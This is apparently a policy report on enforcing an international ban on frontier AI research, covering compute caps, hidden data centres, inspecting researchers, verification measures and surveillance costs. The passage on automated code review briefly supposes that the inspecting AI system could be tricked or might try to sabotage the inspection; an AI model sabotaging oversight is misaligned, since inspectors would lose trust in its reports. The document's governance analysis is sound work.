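The best evidence on this is Barnett's 2025 study, which found that about half of 36 pre-training methods could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett counted only methods used in DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3 or the three earlier models they built on. For each method, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also noted how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

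The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight P100 chips, a model from 2016. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, eight of them could repeat all the experiments in about three and a half hours.

A cap on total operations, set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would also have allowed about half of the methods. But it wouldn't always have stopped the same methods as the cap on hardware. ZeRO, which spreads the data a model needs during training across many chips, took almost no operations to test but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so only the hardware cap would have stopped it.

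Barnett concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to dramatically slow the search for better methods unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. He adds that American export controls probably don't slow this research much either, because rival countries already have enough chips for it.

Caps may stop more research in future. Among methods that took a significant number of operations to develop, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the hardware used slightly more than doubled each year. If both trends continue until 2028, a typical new method will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s to develop. That is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

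The study could be wrong in either direction. It omits failed attempts, anything that companies keep secret, and post-training methods like the reinforcement learning behind o1. On the other hand, most of these researchers were not working under a cap. With a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and leave their chips running for longer. Barnett therefore expects a cap to stop less research than his figures suggest.

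### Proving a method at full scale

Supporters of restriction can reply that researchers still need far more chips to show that a new method works, especially if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the biggest improvements depend on scale. But Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research.

It also matters how large a test has to be before anyone notices it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined what a hidden data centre would look like at different sizes:

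| Chips (H100s) | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. That is only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site that a government deliberately hid could also be harder to find than the table suggests, and they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Of the 20.2 million AI chips they count worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would still leave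 roughly a million unaccounted for.

A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would probably escape notice, and could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. If a new architecture needed only a tenth of the compute, that month would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁵ operations. The need for a full-scale test is therefore a good safeguard against methods that modestly improve very large models, but a much weaker one against the kind of highly efficient new paradigm that a regulator would most want to catch.

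### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Inspectors could also watch the people who do the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives rough numbers:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A common belief in the field; the head of one laboratory put it below 150 |
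| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models total 2,708, and some companies publish no list |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | For example, 4.8 million people have taken one popular course |

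Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier research. That is few enough to interview. If each inspector did 100 interviews a year, 50 inspectors could interview all 5,000 company researchers annually, and 700 could interview everyone who attends the conferences. A government would also struggle to recruit many leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing their disappearance from public work.

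These numbers mostly cover people who improve today's models, and a new paradigm might come from someone who isn't on any list. Only eight people wrote the transformer paper. The draft treaty acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative paradigm undetected.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's catalogue contains 28 measures that could help countries check whether others are obeying a research ban. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check how known chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous methods and models from spreading. Some aren't ready to use.

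Scher puts whistleblowers first among the measures against covert projects. An insider could expose a project that satellites would miss. Governments would set up secure, anonymous channels and offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

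Whistleblowing is less likely to expose small projects. Suppose each member of a team has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A team of 100 then has an 87% chance of being reported within a year, but a team of five has only a 10% chance. Inspectors would also need access to the suspected site to investigate a tip. The draft treaty would give them access within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed. Since the council would at first consist of the US and China, either could block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious.

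For declared organisations, such as AI companies that stopped frontier research but went on selling existing models, Scher's first choice is automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a file containing a new training algorithm, so most trade secrets would stay private. However, inspectors would have to be sure the system saw everything, which is hard to prove. Someone might also trick the system, or it might try to sabotage the inspection. Human auditors on site could catch some of these problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

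Reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips is probably the most useful check for a new architecture. A covert team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but would then want a big cluster to train a large model. If inspectors reviewed every large run for unfamiliar methods, they could discover the new method without finding the laboratory. They would still miss a team that had enough hidden chips to train the large model too.

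Governments could limit the spread of knowledge by making AI companies protect the algorithms they already have. Officials would examine how well each company guards its research, which would show how easily a rogue group could obtain the best methods, but not whether one had already done so. A group that couldn't steal them would have to start from what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier. Protecting algorithms would therefore only delay a covert project, and the delay is uncertain because some algorithmic secrets are small enough for an employee to remember.

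Small secrets can matter a great deal, though. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld several results from publication before the United States built the atomic bomb. One showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite incorrectly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for key experiments. But the physicists who withheld the results chose to do so, and few governments could have built a bomb even with the graphite result. Many more people could use a better way to train AI, and many of them would want to publish it.

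### How much research would a ban stop?

A ban can be effective even if some violators aren't caught. Most people obey the law, and investors would be reluctant to fund work that could put them in prison. Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

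*If Anyone Builds It* is more optimistic, and guesses that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. Neither figure comes from data. Even if 99.9% were right, the remaining 0.1% would be 5 of 5,000 company researchers, but 10,000 of 10 million people with basic technical knowledge.

A ban might slow progress by less than it reduces research effort. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability now falls threefold a year, and a ban removes 90% of the research effort. If progress is proportional to effort, the next threefold fall would take ten years. If progress depends on the square root of effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, it would take just over three. A ban could therefore keep a compute threshold useful for several more years, but not indefinitely.

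The political collapse of an agreement to restrict AI may be a bigger danger than secret research. The AI Futures Project has written a scenario called *Plan A*, in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the group guesses that a covert project would have about a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms top experts before 2040, and that the agreement would have about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then.

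### Why a known method is so hard to take back

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers a refusal to allow international inspections reversible, since governments can change their minds, but thinks it would be difficult to get untracked chips back under control. He rates the arrival of a new paradigm as almost impossible to reverse, along with continued algorithmic progress and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models.

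A government with enough political support could search for chips and confiscate them, but it can't remove knowledge of a method. It can only lower the compute threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips. Barnett says this would probably stop working if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

A new method doesn't always have this effect, even if everyone learns about it. Barnett gives the example of models that become more capable by reasoning for longer. If they became dangerous only after using an enormous amount of compute, they might need large clusters that governments already monitored. A regulator therefore needs to ask how much hardware a new method would require, as well as whether it could stay secret.

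### When AI systems do the research

Measures aimed at researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the same work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that an AI workforce could be equivalent to about 20 million researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on a research task that would take a person a working day. A tenfold error either way would put the figure between 2 million and 200 million.

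The calculation assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost about as much to run as current ones. They might cost more, but the estimate is large enough to leave a lot of room for error. Using the middle estimate, a hidden site with one ten-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity would have the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. Inspectors couldn't find these AI researchers through employment records, and very few people would need to know about the project, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

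Deleting a model that can do AI research might not solve the problem. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Governments would therefore have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, including on small clusters.

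According to Scher, most covert projects need both experts and compute until AI systems are good enough at research to replace the experts, and after that they need only compute. In late 2026, AI seemed to be partway to that point. Agents were running many experiments, but models had done badly in Epoch AI's test of whether they could invent a training technique. Watching researchers is therefore still useful, but becoming less so.

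Automation makes enforcement easier in one respect, because monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Many AI companies already scan their models' activity for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list without much trouble. It would be much harder to convince foreign inspectors that the scans covered every model on every relevant chip.

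### The costs for researchers and lawful work

Effective monitoring of people would be intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists tools that a halt to dangerous AI development might need, including tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring their computers. Scher's catalogue adds lie detectors and secure workplaces where researchers can't bring personal devices.

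Scher admits that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. If 10 of 5,000 researchers were breaking a ban, and a test flagged 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, it would flag 8 guilty people and 499 innocent ones. Fewer than 2% of the people flagged would have broken the ban.

Governments could rely more on rewards. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work to make them less likely to help other countries build weapons. Doing the same for all 5,000 AI researchers would cost $5 billion a year if each one cost $1 million. That is expensive, but it would restrict researchers' freedom much less than following them around.

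A ban would probably also discourage a lot of lawful research. The draft treaty would forbid countries from assisting prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. A lecturer might then leave a topic out of a course because nobody could say exactly where the prohibited part began. Scher suggests researchers in risky fields could register their plans in advance, but accepts that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A cautious student could easily decide to study something else, even if the original project would have made AI safer.

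Supporters can reply that the treaty exempts research on specific applications, and that researchers could get answers from automated reviews much faster than from a medical ethics committee. Fast answers would help as long as researchers could appeal them, but an unexplained refusal would still leave researchers guessing about what they could safely try next.

### Could governments abuse these powers?

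Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, fears that *Plan A* would give states tools for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes him at length. He argues that state power has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has. He also says the plan's monitoring, which includes taps on data centres' networks, would detect countries that broke the agreement but do little to stop officials from abusing their new powers.

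The group replies that the US government can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. Under *Plan A*, companies would also have to make their research public, so outsiders could check the evidence behind any ban on a training method.

Commerce's order to Anthropic in June 2026 supports the first part of this reply, but stopping one company's product in an emergency is different from keeping files on thousands of scientists. The second part is harder to apply to a dangerous new architecture, because people could learn how to build it from the published evidence for a ban. The draft treaty would ban publication instead, but the public would then have to trust officials who say that the danger is real. A court that could examine the evidence in private would partly solve this problem.

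Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares *Plan A*'s rules on chips with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance but has not led to dictatorship. The essay concedes that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom.

The comparison is fairly convincing for chips, which a small number of large companies make, but less so for research, which thousands of people can do on hardware that inspectors can't find. The essay also mentions that the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and helped create drug cartels. A ban on small AI experiments might resemble the cocaine ban more than the rules on Xanax, because enforcing it could mean searching people's homes and computers.

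Supporters of a ban also argue that waiting would lead to more surveillance. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, says that a ban today need not intrude on ordinary people any more than controls on nuclear weapons do, because advanced AI still depends on specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. It adds that if research continues, people may be able to do dangerous work on a laptop in ten years. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but they expect much more invasive measures if governments wait until dangerous systems are in use.

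This is a good argument for controlling large clusters early. It is weaker for small experiments, which often already need very little hardware. A government that wanted to find every such experiment would need intrusive powers now.

### Research driven into secrecy

A ban could also leave governments knowing less about AI. Researchers publish many of their methods, so anyone can see roughly what is possible and start working on safeguards. If publishing became a crime, some of the remaining research would be done in secret state programmes or by people willing to break the law. Safety researchers might not learn about a new architecture until someone used it.

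*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that underground networks might form, but expects progress to slow immensely if police and intelligence agencies pursue them as seriously as they pursue people who try to enrich uranium in a garage. Illegal researchers would also find it harder to get money and chips. Scher notes that a few might still publish for ideological reasons, which would make them easier to find.

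Some discoveries would also happen by accident. The draft treaty would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting them. A researcher who came across a much cheaper way to train models while working on a permitted project could then tell the authorities. The system would work best if the law protected people who reported promptly from punishment, because otherwise an honest researcher might be safest saying nothing.
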